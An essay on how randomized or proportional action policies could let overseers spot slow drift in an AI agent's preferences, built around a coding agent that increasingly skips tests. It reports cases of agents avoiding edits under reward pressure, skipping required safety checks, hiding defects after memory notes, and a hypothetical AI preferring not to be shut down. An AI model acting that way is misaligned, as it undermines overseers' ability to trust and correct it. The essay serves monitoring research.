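# Randomized and proportional AI actions as a way to see gradual changes in an AI's preferences

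## How a slow change in preferences can produce a sudden change in behaviour

AI agents carry out tasks by choosing their own actions, such as which file to edit or when to stop. They have preferences at least in the thin sense that they rank some options above others and act on the ranking. Developers shape these preferences in training and test them before release, but they may keep changing once the agent is in use. Whether anyone notices depends a good deal on how the agent turns preferences into actions. An agent that always takes its top-ranked option can behave the same way for months while its preferences shift, then switch suddenly when another option becomes top-ranked. If the agent instead chose randomly, with odds that follow its preferences, or did more of whatever it preferred more strongly, the same shift might appear as a slow trend, early enough for people to step in.

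### Terms and a running example

Suppose a coding agent handles 200 tasks a week. After writing the code for each task, it either runs or skips the full tests, which check that the program still works.

The agent's *policy* is a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). This includes an agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because that action has a probability of one. The *preference gap*, d, is how much more the agent values one option than another. Here it is the value of skipping the tests minus the value of running them, so the agent prefers testing when d is negative. *Preference drift* is a gradual change in this gap after deployment, from further training, memory or reflection.

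A *deterministic policy* always takes the highest-valued option, so the coding agent runs the tests on every task while d is below zero, even if only slightly. A *stochastic policy* chooses at random with set probabilities, so the agent might skip the tests on 5% of tasks at one value of d and on 12% at a higher value. A *proportional policy* varies the amount of testing without any randomness. The agent would run most of the test suite when it strongly favours testing, and less of the suite as that preference weakens.

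### The deterministic case

Let the gap start at −3 and rise by 0.1 a week, so that in week t

d(t) = −3 + 0.1t.

The gap reaches −2 in week 10, −1 in week 20 and zero in week 30. Under a deterministic policy, only the sign of the gap affects the agent's choice. From week 0 to week 29 the gap rises by 2.9, but the agent runs the tests on all 6,000 of its tasks, so an observer sees no change. The two options tie in week 30. By week 31 the gap has risen only 0.2 above its week 29 level, and from then on the agent skips the tests on every task.

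Suppose an overseer's log for weeks 1 to 29 shows 5,800 tasks and 5,800 test runs. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the overseer can be 95% confident that the agent's rate of skipping tests in those weeks was below about 0.05%. But this doesn't help forecast week 31, because the log can't distinguish a gap that has stayed at −3 from one that started there and has risen by 0.1 a week. Both hypotheses give the log a probability of exactly one, so the likelihood ratio is one and Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. An overseer who gave drift a one in ten chance before reading the log should still do so afterwards. The log is equally consistent with the agent growing steadily more attached to its tests. It excludes only a drift so fast that the gap would already have crossed zero, which from a start of −3 means more than about 0.103 a week. Even that requires knowing the starting gap,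 which the log doesn't show.

A busier agent would not help either, because 200,000 identical decisions a week would be as uninformative as 200. The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where the task is to work out from an agent's behaviour what reward (a numerical measure of success) it is pursuing. Skalse and colleagues note that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) likewise point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For deterministic policies, this is because an observer learns which action ranks highest but, as Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) remark in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nothing about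 how far behind the others are.

The sudden change in behaviour depends largely on the assumption that the tasks are alike. In practice, some test suites take two minutes and others take two hours, and an agent that is beginning to value speed will presumably skip the slow ones first. If the gaps on individual tasks were spread evenly within 1 of the average, the first skipped tests would appear just after week 20, half the tasks would go untested by week 30, and all of them by week 40. Variety among tasks can therefore partly reveal a gradual change in preferences, as a random policy is designed to do. But an overseer cannot count on that variety, especially when an agent repeats one routine job.

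Language models show something like the deterministic case when developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained models on sentences whose correct last word has a near-synonym, such as "shame" with "guilt" as its rival. The probability of the correct word often rose steadily but never overtook the rival's. Anyone who looked only at the model's top-ranked word would have seen no effect of training. The study covers ten hand-picked sentences and a handful of models, so it is only an illustration. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes more generally that a capability may emerge suddenly while the mechanisms beneath it develop gradually, and concludes that behavioural tests of a partly trained model offer limited assurance about the finished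 one.

### Making the action follow the gap

The proposed remedy is to replace the deterministic policy with one whose output varies smoothly with the gap. This changes the rule that converts the agent's preferences into actions, but not the preferences themselves. The softmax rule, for instance, sets the log-odds of skipping equal to the gap divided by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 1, an agent would skip the tests on about 9 of its 200 tasks in week 0, 24 in week 10 and 54 in week 20. The drift would be clear from this log by week 20, ten weeks before the gap changes sign, whereas the first log showed no trace of it.

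Theory supports, within limits, the idea that randomized actions can reveal gradual changes in preferences. Cao and colleagues show that the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning largely disappears for agents that earn a bonus for varying their choices, and so act at random to a controlled degree. Observers can then recover the reward up to a constant if they see the agent act under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. Detecting drift requires less information. In a single environment, if the observer knows how random the policy is, the odds between two actions determine the difference in their total value, including future consequences. Only the split of that value between immediate and future reward remains unknown.

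Randomization also has three drawbacks. First, it makes the agent less predictable. A user who submits the same task twice may get tested code one time and untested code the next, and a developer may be unable to reproduce a failure. Second, people can exploit a random policy by repeating a request until the agent takes the rarer action they want. This is a nuisance if the action is skipping tests, but it could be much worse if the request is for something dangerous. Third, a random policy produces *bad draws*, harmful or inferior actions that the agent takes only because the random choice happened to select them. The 9 skipped test runs in week 0 are all bad draws by the agent's own ranking, and any of them could let a serious fault through. A deterministic agent would have skipped none. Proportional policies avoid bad draws because they involve no chance, but they only work for actions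 that can be done in part, such as running a test suite, and not for all-or-nothing actions such as deleting a database.

### Why preferences might drift after release

None of this would be worth paying for if an agent's preferences stayed put. There are reasons to think that they sometimes do not.

Further training is the most obvious way for an AI's preferences to change gradually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. The reward depended partly on the edits that the model made, and carried no penalty for code that it did not write. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor's monitoring detected a fall in the share of responses containing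 edits, and the company changed the reward. This is about as close as a public case comes to the worked example, because training in deployment shifted a coding agent towards avoiding part of its job, and the shift was visible as a change in how often it made edits.

Memory can have the same effect without retraining. Many agents now write notes to themselves and read them in later sessions. In experiments by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (*The Memory Trap*, 2026), users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The agents wrote this down, often as a standing rule. In later simulated tasks with high stakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a required check in 66 to 81% of episodes, depending on the type of task, compared with under 1% without notes. With the notes, agents skipped even safety checks that they could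 have run themselves without troubling anyone. In another experiment, agents legitimately updated stale tests. With their notes on that work, they later rewrote correct tests that were catching real defects.

These results make drift more credible, but they do not show that it is slow. After a single session of harmless test repairs, Sonnet 4.6 hid the defect in 52% of episodes, compared with 11% when it had no memory. If one note can shift an agent that much, the worked example's steady drift of 0.1 a week is a convenient assumption, and no decision rule will give much warning of a jump.

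Reflection and contact between copies of a model are more speculative routes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motives at release could acquire dangerous ones during deployment, and that these could spread to other copies through shared code, memory files or altered prompts. Tests before release would then show only what the system was like at the start. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term route to AIs that consistently work against their developers, but thinks it quite unlikely for current systems because they are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning and stealth.

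*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, a November 2025 post by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, makes the most general claim about drift. Its *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* holds that if developers' measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable, an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the developers select for apparent alignment at each step. The argument borrows from thermodynamics. Alignment is a highly specific condition, like the warmth of a pot in a cold room, and random changes tend to destroy such conditions. Selection can delay this for a time, but a fixed detector has a finite number of flaws, and selection never removes the misaligned systems that happen to evade it.

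Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment that escapes every detector is also a highly specific condition, so it is unclear why drift should run in that direction. The usual answer is a counting argument, which assumes that far more possible models are covertly misaligned than aligned, that training can move from one kind to the other without losing performance on the way, and that long training tends to end up with whichever kind is more numerous. As far as Clymer and colleagues knew, nobody had tested any of these assumptions.

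The evidence that Clymer and colleagues present is mixed. Other researchers had found that agents' goals shift during long tasks, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no training in harmlessness or honesty, produced reasoning that looked mostly benign. In a small experiment of their own, Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on instructions that neither rewarded nor penalized alignment, then posed dilemmas in which the model could break the law to protect itself, and found that it hardly drifted. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell again, which the hypothesis does not predict and they could not explain. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false of current language-model agents, though it may describe more powerful systems better.

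That verdict seems right on the evidence available at the time. But there is a case for watching an agent's preferences if any important preference sometimes changes after release, even if agents do not generally become misaligned. Composer and the note-taking agents show that important behaviour, at least, does sometimes change after release.

### What a useful warning must provide

The deterministic agent does eventually give a clear signal, 200 untested tasks in a week, but only after its behaviour has changed. Ecologists have the same problem with regime shifts, which are abrupt changes in an ecosystem from one state to another. By the time the damage is visible, it is often too late to avert the shift, so *Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) advises against waiting for evidence of harm before acting. An overseer of AI systems has one advantage over ecologists,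 because the threshold in the worked example lies in the decision rule, which a designer can change.

Whether drift is detected early enough depends on how long a correction takes. The *warning time* is the interval between the first reliable detection of drift and when the gap changes sign. If retraining and retesting the coding agent takes four weeks, a detection in week 28 comes two weeks too late, however certain it is. Cursor, which releases a new version every five hours, could manage with a much shorter warning time.

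The signal must also stand out from noise, because 14 skipped test runs in a week when 9 were expected may reflect either drift or chance. Overseers also have to measure the right behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a single overall score would have missed the change, because the drift was concentrated in particular dimensions of behaviour. A change in test-skipping could be missed in the same way if it were averaged with twenty other habits. An agent that behaves differently when it recognizes that people are watching presents a harder problem.

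An agent that skips tests at random so that overseers can track its preferences also ships untested code every week, even if those preferences never change. This serves no purpose if nobody has decided what to do when the number of skipped runs rises. Biggs and colleagues recommend research into the critical levels of an indicator rather than merely detecting change, along with institutions that can respond quickly to warnings. For the coding agent, this would mean deciding in advance how many skipped runs in a week should lead somebody to take it out of service.

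## Choosing a randomized rule whose frequencies follow the strength of preference

An agent can act at random in many ways, and most of them would give an overseer no early sign of drift. The softmax rule does give one, because it ties the frequency of an action to the strength of the agent's preference for it. For two options it can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = d / T,

where p is the probability of skipping the tests and T is the temperature. The left-hand side, the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). With more than two options, the probability of each is proportional to exp(u/T), where u is its value to the agent.

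### Where the softmax rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the form of the rule in 1959 from two assumptions, which are restated in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021). The first is that a chooser offered any two options has some chance of picking either. The second, Luce's choice axiom, is that the probability of picking an option from a large menu equals the probability of picking anything from a smaller menu that contains it, times the probability of picking that option when only the smaller menu is offered. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available.

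The rest of the derivation is short. Take any option z as a yardstick and let v(a) be the log-odds of a against z. The odds of a against b are then exp(v(a) − v(b)) in every menu, and because the probabilities must add up to one,

p(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)),

where the sum runs over all the options in the menu.

This fixes the shape of the rule but does not link it to the agent's preferences. The number v only summarizes choice frequencies, and for a menu of two options the axiom rules nothing out, since any probability strictly between zero and one has a log-odds. A designer can create the link by setting v equal to u/T, but an overseer who assumes the link holds for an agent that somebody else built has to check it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues provide one kind of check, for a chooser who faces the same options under different deadlines. They give testable conditions under which a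 single set of values, with more noise when time is short, explains all the choices.

The choice axiom also makes the agent's choice rates depend on how the options are divided. Suppose a software update splits "skip the tests" into two options that the agent values equally, skipping them silently and skipping them with a note in the log. Each has the same odds against running the tests as the original option did, so in week 0, at a temperature of 1, the overall skip rate rises from 4.7% to 9.1%. The log-odds rise by 0.69, as much as seven weeks of drift would produce, although no preference has changed. Overseers who rely on a softmax rule therefore need to keep the menu fixed, or at least know when it changes.

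Economists usually reach the same formula through *random utility*, an approach associated with Daniel McFadden. The chooser adds a random error to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. If the errors are independent draws from a type I extreme value distribution (a lopsided bell curve), multiplied by T, then the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve. The probability that the total for skipping comes out ahead is

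p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)),

which is the softmax rule again. In the economics of consumer choice, the errors stand for misjudgements or for influences that the analyst cannot see. An AI agent can add them on purpose. A designer who has a deterministic agent with explicit values for its options could thus make it a softmax agent by adding the right noise to those values before it picks the highest.

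The rule also emerges as the solution to an optimization problem. Let the agent maximize its expected value plus T times the *entropy* of its choice, a measure of unpredictability that is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest when all options are equally likely. With two options, and leaving out a constant, the agent maximizes

p·d + T·[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives d = T ln(p/(1 − p)), so the log-odds equal d/T. The slope of the entropy term grows without bound as p approaches 0, which is why a softmax agent never gives an option zero probability. In week 0, at a temperature of 1, the coding agent loses about 0.14 units of value per task by sometimes skipping the tests, and gains 0.19 units of entropy.

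Other penalties give other rules. *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) covers a general class in which the chooser maximizes expected value minus a convex penalty on the probabilities, and notes that every additive random utility model can take this form. Suppose the penalty is 2(p − ½)². The best skip rate is then ½ + d/4, with a floor of zero and a ceiling of one. The coding agent would run every test until week 10, skip 25% of them in week 20 and 50% in week 30. If its preferences stayed at −3, it would never skip a test, so a stable agent loses much less value under this rule than under softmax. But the skip rate would not reveal the first ten weeks of drift to an overseer, and the designer would have to know the scale of the gap well enough to choose the range over which the rate changes. In theory, the softmax skip rate responds to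 every change in the gap, although in practice very low probabilities produce too few skips to reveal the drift.

### Adding a reference policy

A more general version of softmax starts from a *reference policy*, which sets the agent's probabilities before its values come into play. Each option's probability is then proportional to its reference probability times exp(u/T), and for two options

log-odds of skipping = log-odds under the reference policy + d/T.

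This version is the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of a model's answers, then train the language model to maximize that reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to the reference ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the solution, which is the formula above with the reward in place of u and β in place of T. If the reference policy gives all options equal probability, the KL penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus. Without any penalty, the optimum is a deterministic policy.

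How an overseer should read a skip rate depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy skips the tests on 1% of tasks. At a temperature of 1, the coding agent then skips 0.05% of test runs in week 0 and only 1% in week 30, when it has become indifferent between the two options. It doesn't reach 50% until week 76. A skip rate above the reference rate therefore shows that the agent has come to prefer skipping, even if that rate is far below 50%. A reference policy that never skips would hide the drift, since no finite value can raise a probability of zero.

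An overseer who knows the reference policy and the temperature can also work backwards from frequencies to preferences, because

d = T × (observed log-odds − reference log-odds).

Raheja and Pochhi describe the same inversion as the basis of direct preference optimization, a training method that calculates the reward from the policy's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward model. An overseer who uses the inversion has to assume that training reached its optimum, although in practice training can remove much more of a model's randomness than the formula implies. The overseer also has to assume that the agent's own ranking of its options matches the reward its developers used.

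### Drift as a straight line

With equal reference probabilities, the coding agent's log-odds of skipping in week t are (−3 + 0.1t)/T, so steady drift appears as a straight line with a slope of 0.1/T a week. At a temperature of 1, the odds of skipping grow by about 10.5% a week and double roughly every seven weeks. The skip rate follows an S-shaped curve. It rises by about half a percentage point a week at the start and by 2.5 points a week around week 30, although the preference gap changes at a constant rate.

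The table gives the probability that the agent skips the tests on any one task.

| Week | Gap d | Deterministic | Softmax, T = 1 | Softmax, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0% | 4.7% | under 0.000001% |
| 10 | −2.0 | 0% | 11.9% | under 0.000001% |
| 20 | −1.0 | 0% | 26.9% | 0.0045% |
| 25 | −0.5 | 0% | 37.8% | 0.67% |
| 29 | −0.1 | 0% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 30 | 0 | tie | 50% | 50% |
| 31 | 0.1 | 100% | 52.5% | 73.1% |

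At a temperature of 0.1, the line in log-odds is still straight and is ten times as steep, but most of it can't be observed in the agent's behavior. The expected number of skipped test runs over the first 24 weeks is less than one. The agent then skips one or two in week 25, about ten in week 27 and 54 in week 29. The skip rate takes 59 weeks to climb from 5% to 95% at a temperature of 1, and about six weeks at 0.1.

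Too high a temperature also weakens the signal. At T = 10, the skip rate would rise only from 42.6% at the start to 50% in week 30, so the drift would be hard to see. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate both extremes with a person who picks one of several QR codes and receives a euro for every black square in it. Without time to look, the person makes a choice unrelated to the number of squares. With unlimited time, the person always picks the code with the most black squares, as a deterministic agent would. Choices carry information about the size of the differences only when the person has time to check some of the squares but not all.

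An overseer can use the line to forecast when the log-odds will cross zero without knowing the temperature T. If the log-odds are −3 in week 0 and −2 in week 10, the forecast crossing is in week 30 whatever T is, because T scales the slope and the starting value by the same factor. This forecast does require that T stay constant. If the gap stayed at −3 while T rose from 1 to 1.5, the log-odds would rise to −2, just as they do after ten weeks of real drift. But a rising temperature can only bring the log-odds closer to zero, never past it. It also shrinks the log-odds of all the agent's other choices by the same factor, so an overseer can distinguish it from drift by tracking several unrelated decisions.

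### Why randomness alone is not enough

Many reinforcement learning systems use an *epsilon-greedy* rule to explore. The agent chooses among all the options with equal probability on a fixed share of decisions, epsilon, and takes the best option on the rest. With an epsilon of 0.1, the coding agent skips the tests on 5% of tasks from week 0 to week 29 and on 95% from week 31. Before the switch, it skips about 10 test runs a week, compared with the softmax agent's 9 in week 0, but these skips contain no information about the gap.

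Epsilon-greedy misses gradual drift because it uses only the ranking of the options. Any proposed rule can be tested for this flaw by changing the agent's values while preserving their order, for instance by shrinking the gap from −3 to −0.1, and checking whether the probabilities change. If they don't, the rule cannot reveal drift before the ranking changes.

*Quantilizers* fail this test as well. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as a model of what people would do. It ranks those actions by value and samples from the top fraction of the distribution. Suppose the trusted distribution skips the tests 10% of the time and the agent samples from the top half. While the agent prefers testing, the top half contains only test runs, so it never skips. Once it prefers skipping, skipped runs make up 10 of the top 50 percentage points, so the skip rate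 jumps from 0% to 20%. This jump is smaller than a deterministic agent's because the trusted distribution limits how far the agent can go, which is the basis of the quantilizer's bound on harm, but it happens just as late. With hundreds of different actions, the change may be more gradual because they cross the cut-off one at a time, but this would be due to the variety of actions, not the rule.

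In *probability matching*, the agent picks each option with a probability equal to its credence that the option is best, so an agent that is 90% sure that testing is better runs the tests on 90% of tasks. Suppose its estimate of the gap has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The skip rate would then be 0.1% in week 0, 2.3% in week 10, 15.9% in week 20 and 50% in week 30, which is a usable trend. But this trend depends on the agent's doubt, which takes the place of the temperature. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the skip rate in week 20 would be practically zero. An agent that became surer of its judgement with experience would therefore show less and less of its drift. If it became less sure, it would appear to drift even though only its confidence had changed.

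The word "proportional" can mislead here too. Fosgerau and Rehbeck assume that people choose each option with a probability proportional to a non-negative measure of how strongly they prefer it, so an option with twice the strength has twice the probability. Suppose the coding agent's value for testing stays at 4 while its value for skipping rises from 1 to 4 over the 30 weeks. If the agent used these values directly as strengths, its skip rate would rise from 20% to 50%. Adding 10 to both values would leave the gap between them unchanged but raise the starting skip rate to 44%. This happens because the rule depends on the ratio of the values, which changes with where the scale has its zero, and that is usually arbitrary for an AI's preferences. Softmax avoids this problem by making probabilities proportional to exp(u/T), so adding a constant to every u has no effect.

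### When the stakes are large

The most serious objection to softmax is that it acts almost like the deterministic rule when an AI sees one option as vastly better than the others. It came up on LessWrong, an online forum, in a discussion of the post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*. One commenter had argued against always taking the top-ranked plan, because estimates of value are uncertain and the top-ranked plan is often just the one with the most favourable error. They said something closer to softmax handles the uncertainty better. Another commenter asked what difference this would make to an AI with a flawed goal that does not want people to shut it down. If the AI estimates that staying on is vastly better than shutting down, softmax gives staying on a probability close to one. The first commenter replied that small errors in an AI's goal matter less than people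 think, because the distant future is too uncertain for them to grow, but this does not answer the objection.

The arithmetic is simple. Softmax depends only on the ratio d/T, and

10d / T = d / (T/10),

so multiplying the stakes by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, note the same equivalence in a model of costly learning, where multiplying the cost by some factor changes the agent's best rule exactly as dividing all its values by that factor would. Suppose the coding agent also works on payment software, where everything about testing matters ten times as much to it. The gap there starts at −30 and rises by 1 a week. At a temperature of 1, its skip rates are those in the last column of the table, and the drift stays invisible until about week 25. At a hundred times the stakes, the climb from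 5% to 95% would take about four days.

How much this matters depends on whether the drift grows with the stakes. If the payment gap started at −30 but rose by only 0.1 a week, the overseer would see almost no change for five years. The last 30 weeks before the crossing would then look exactly like the first 30 weeks of the original example, with the skip rate rising from 4.7% to 50%. A gap that moves continuously has to pass through the range where softmax is informative, and the length of the warning depends on how fast it does so. Large stakes shorten the warning when they magnify the drift. This seems likely when the drift comes from a change in how much the agent values something, such as its own time, since a small change in that value shifts the gap a lot when a lot of time is at stake. In the shutdown example, the AI already prefers the dangerous option by a wide margin, so it is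 too late for a warning.

Scaling the temperature to the stakes would preserve the signal, but only by keeping the agent equally erratic when mistakes are more serious. At T = 10, the payment agent would show the same trend as the original agent, starting at 4.7%. It would initially skip the tests on about 9 of every 200 payment tasks, and each skipped run would be ten times as bad by the agent's own values. Its expected loss per task would be 1.4 units, compared with 0.14 for the original agent and practically zero for the payment agent at T = 1. Few people would accept this for payments, and nobody should accept it for a decision that could lead to deaths.

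The designer also needs a measure of the stakes that is separate from the preference gap. If the agent standardized its own values by, for instance, dividing them by the difference between its best and worst options, then with two options the standardized gap would always be −1 or +1, because that difference is the size of the gap itself. At a temperature of one third, the skip rate would stay at 4.7% until week 30 and then jump to 95.3%, which is epsilon-greedy behaviour again. People can avoid this by setting a fixed temperature for each category of task in advance. Designers could also confine the randomness to low-stakes tasks and treat those as a sample of the agent's general preferences, but an agent may come to neglect tests on trivial scripts without becoming more willing to neglect them on payment software.

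### Which costs guarantee a continuous response

Economists have studied the closely related question of when an agent's best rule will vary continuously with its circumstances. In their models, the agent chooses a probability for each action in each possible state of the world, and incurs a penalty that depends on the whole rule. The penalty usually represents the effort of finding out which state has occurred, but Morris and Yang point out in *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* (2021) that it could also represent the effort of controlling one's actions.

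Morris and Yang study people deciding whether to invest, where investing pays more when the state is better and when more of the others invest. A rule for investing can have a jump, such as never investing below some threshold and always investing above it. People will choose continuous rules if every rule with a jump is infinitely costly, or if its cost is finite but some slightly smoothed version always saves more in cost than it can lose in payoff. But if sharpening a rule around a threshold raises its cost only in proportion to the change in the rule, people can still choose rules with jumps, and when costs are small the jump can occur at any threshold within a wide range. The cost economists use most often, the reduction in entropy, is of this kind because it treats neighbouring states as no harder to tell apart than distant ones.

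Softmax also comes from an entropy term, so this result needs careful interpretation. A softmax agent's frequencies are always continuous in its preference gap, but they can jump over time, or as anything else that affects the gap changes, if the gap itself jumps. In the investment game, one person's gap can jump because the others' behaviour does.

The same thing could happen among copies of the coding agent. Suppose skipping the tests becomes more attractive to each copy as more of the others do it, perhaps because they share a schedule, and this effect widens the gap by 5 units when every copy skips. Each copy follows the softmax rule at a temperature of 1, and its underlying gap rises from −3 by the usual 0.1 a week. Once the copies have adjusted to one another, they skip about 6% of test runs in week 0 and 19% in week 6. In week 7 the low skip rate is no longer stable, and the copies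 settle at about 90%. The group switches abruptly after only a few weeks of rising skip rates, even though each copy's rule is smooth.

Lipnowski and Ravid study what a penalty can guarantee when the agent's values are unknown, which is roughly an overseer's position. They prove that the agent's best rule is continuous in the state for every possible set of values only if discontinuous rules are impossible from the start. This is because, for almost any rule available to the agent, some values would make that rule, or one arbitrarily close to it, the best. A large penalty on discontinuous rules is therefore not enough if the values can be arbitrarily large, but it can be enough if they are bounded. The condition is that, for every discontinuous rule, the reduction in penalty from switching to another rule can be arbitrarily large relative to the difference between the two rules. Both results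 also hold, under mild technical conditions, when the penalty applies directly to the choice rule instead of to learning, which is closer to the case of an AI whose designers penalize determinism.

A continuous rule can still be too steep for an overseer, who would get only a few weeks' notice from softmax at a temperature of 0.1. The rule's maximum slope therefore matters in practice, and Morris and Yang analyse a cost that depends on it. For softmax with two options, the skip rate changes by at most 1/(4T) per unit of change in the gap, where T is the temperature. If the gap drifts by 0.1 a week, the skip rate moves by at most 2.5 percentage points a week at T = 1 and 25 points at T = 0.1. Limiting the change to 5 points a week would require a temperature of at least 0.5. At that temperature, the coding agent would skip about one test run every two weeks at the start, instead of nine a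 week, and would reach a skip rate of 12% in week 20.

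## Scaling how much is done instead of randomizing whether it is done

A softmax agent reveals a gradual change in its preferences by sometimes acting against them. A proportional policy can reveal the same change without such lapses, by varying how much the agent does. Suppose that after writing the code for each task, the coding agent has an hour to divide between testing and other work, such as starting on the next task.

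### Dividing an hour

Let x be the share of the hour that goes to other work and w the weight the agent gives it, leaving a weight of 1 − w for testing. To keep the earlier figures, let the log-odds of w equal the preference gap d, so that w is 4.7% in week 0 and 50% in week 30. Suppose the agent values the hour at

w ln x + (1 − w) ln(1 − x).

Moving a little time from testing to other work then gains w/x and loses (1 − w)/(1 − x) per unit of time. The best split makes the gain and the loss equal, which happens at x = w. The agent spends 2.8 minutes of the hour on other work in week 0, 7.2 in week 10, 16.1 in week 20 and 30 in week 30.

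The gradual change depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra minute on an activity is worth less than the one before. If every minute were worth the same, the hour's value would be wx + (1 − w)(1 − x), which changes by 2w − 1 per unit of x, so the agent would test for the whole hour when w was below 0.5 and not at all when w was above it. At exactly 0.5, every split would be equally good. The agent could choose any amount of testing, but it would behave like the deterministic agent that can only run or skip the tests.

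Both cases belong to a family in which the value of an extra minute on an activity is its weight times the time already spent on it, raised to the power −ρ. The number ρ (rho) is the curvature. At ρ = 1, which is the logarithmic case, doubling the time halves the value of the next minute, and at ρ = 0.1 it lowers that value by only 7%. Setting the two marginal values equal gives

w·x^(−ρ) = (1 − w)·(1 − x)^(−ρ),

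and taking logarithms gives

ln(x/(1 − x)) = (1/ρ) · ln(w/(1 − w)) = d/ρ.

This is the softmax formula with a share in place of a probability and ρ in place of the temperature. As ρ approaches zero, the response approaches a jump.

Economists have long known that the two readings are interchangeable. Anderson, de Palma and Thisse (1988), in *A Representative Consumer Theory of the Logit Model*, derived the softmax form from a single consumer who likes variety and makes no random choices. An appendix to *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (2016) derives it from constant curvature, for a shopper whose spending shares are a softmax of log prices. The equivalence is not complete, since according to *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models* (2015), some variety-loving agents with four or more options match no random utility model. An overseer who sees only that 27% of the week's testing time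 went elsewhere therefore needs a log of each task to tell whether the agent skipped some tests completely or shortened them all.

### When the best share moves smoothly

The *maximum theorem*, which Claude Berge proved in 1959, explains why one agent's share changes gradually and the other's jumps. Suppose the value of a choice varies continuously with both the choice and the weight, and the agent picks from a fixed, closed and bounded range. The best value it can reach then varies continuously with the weight. Its best choice may still jump, but only at a weight where the choices on either side of the jump are tied. Strictly diminishing returns prevent jumps by guaranteeing that there is only one best choice at each weight. In the linear case, the best attainable value is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is continuous even at w = 1/2, where the agent's behaviour flips.

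Randomizing alone does not stop an AI from jumping between always doing a task and always skipping it when its preferences shift slightly. Expected value is linear in the probability of skipping, so it is highest at 0 or 1 unless the two options are tied. Softmax makes the change gradual because its entropy bonus adds curvature to the objective. When the AI chooses how much effort to put in, diminishing returns may supply that curvature without an added bonus.

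Even a smooth response can start late. *ZEBRA* (2026), a method for dividing a budget among the phases of a coding system, models the quality of each phase as a(1 − e^(−b·budget)), which levels off as the budget grows. Suppose both of the coding agent's activities follow this kind of curve with b = 2 per hour, and their values are weighted by w and 1 − w. The best share of other work then follows the same formula as the skip rate under the penalty 2(p − ½)², so the agent gives up no testing time until week 10. On this curve, the marginal value of other work is finite at zero time, so the agent spends no time on it if its weight is small enough. Under constant curvature, that marginal value is infinite, so the agent always spends at least a little time on it.

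The table gives the minutes of other work in each hour.

| Week | Linear value | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | Levelling-off curve, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 7.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 | 15 |
| 30 | any | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 60 | 52.8 | 43.9 | 37.3 | 45 |

Heating engineers face the same choice. A simple on-off thermostat runs the heater at full power when the room is too cold and otherwise turns it off. A proportional controller sets the power according to how far the room is below the target temperature. Someone who could see only the heater could tell whether the room was too cold under either device, but with the proportional controller they could also tell how far below the target it was, unless the heater was already at full power.

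### What one action can reveal

In week 0, a softmax agent at a temperature of 1 skips about 9 of its 200 test runs, give or take 3. Chance alone makes an estimate of its log-odds uncertain by about 0.33, which is as large as three weeks of drift. With ρ = 1, the proportional agent spends 2.8 minutes of every hour on other work in week 0, and 17 seconds more in week 1. If the tasks were identical and the overseer knew ρ, they could calculate the weight exactly from one task and the drift from two tasks a week apart. Real tasks differ, but the proportional agent's drift is still easier to measure even with a fair amount of noise. If the log-odds of the share of time it spends on other work varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 200 tasks would be uncertain by only 0.035.

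When returns do diminish, the proportional agent would choose this split anyway, but it shortens the tests on every task. If it always drops the same three minutes, the same kind of fault can go undetected in all 200 tasks each week, whereas the softmax agent would test 191 of them in full.

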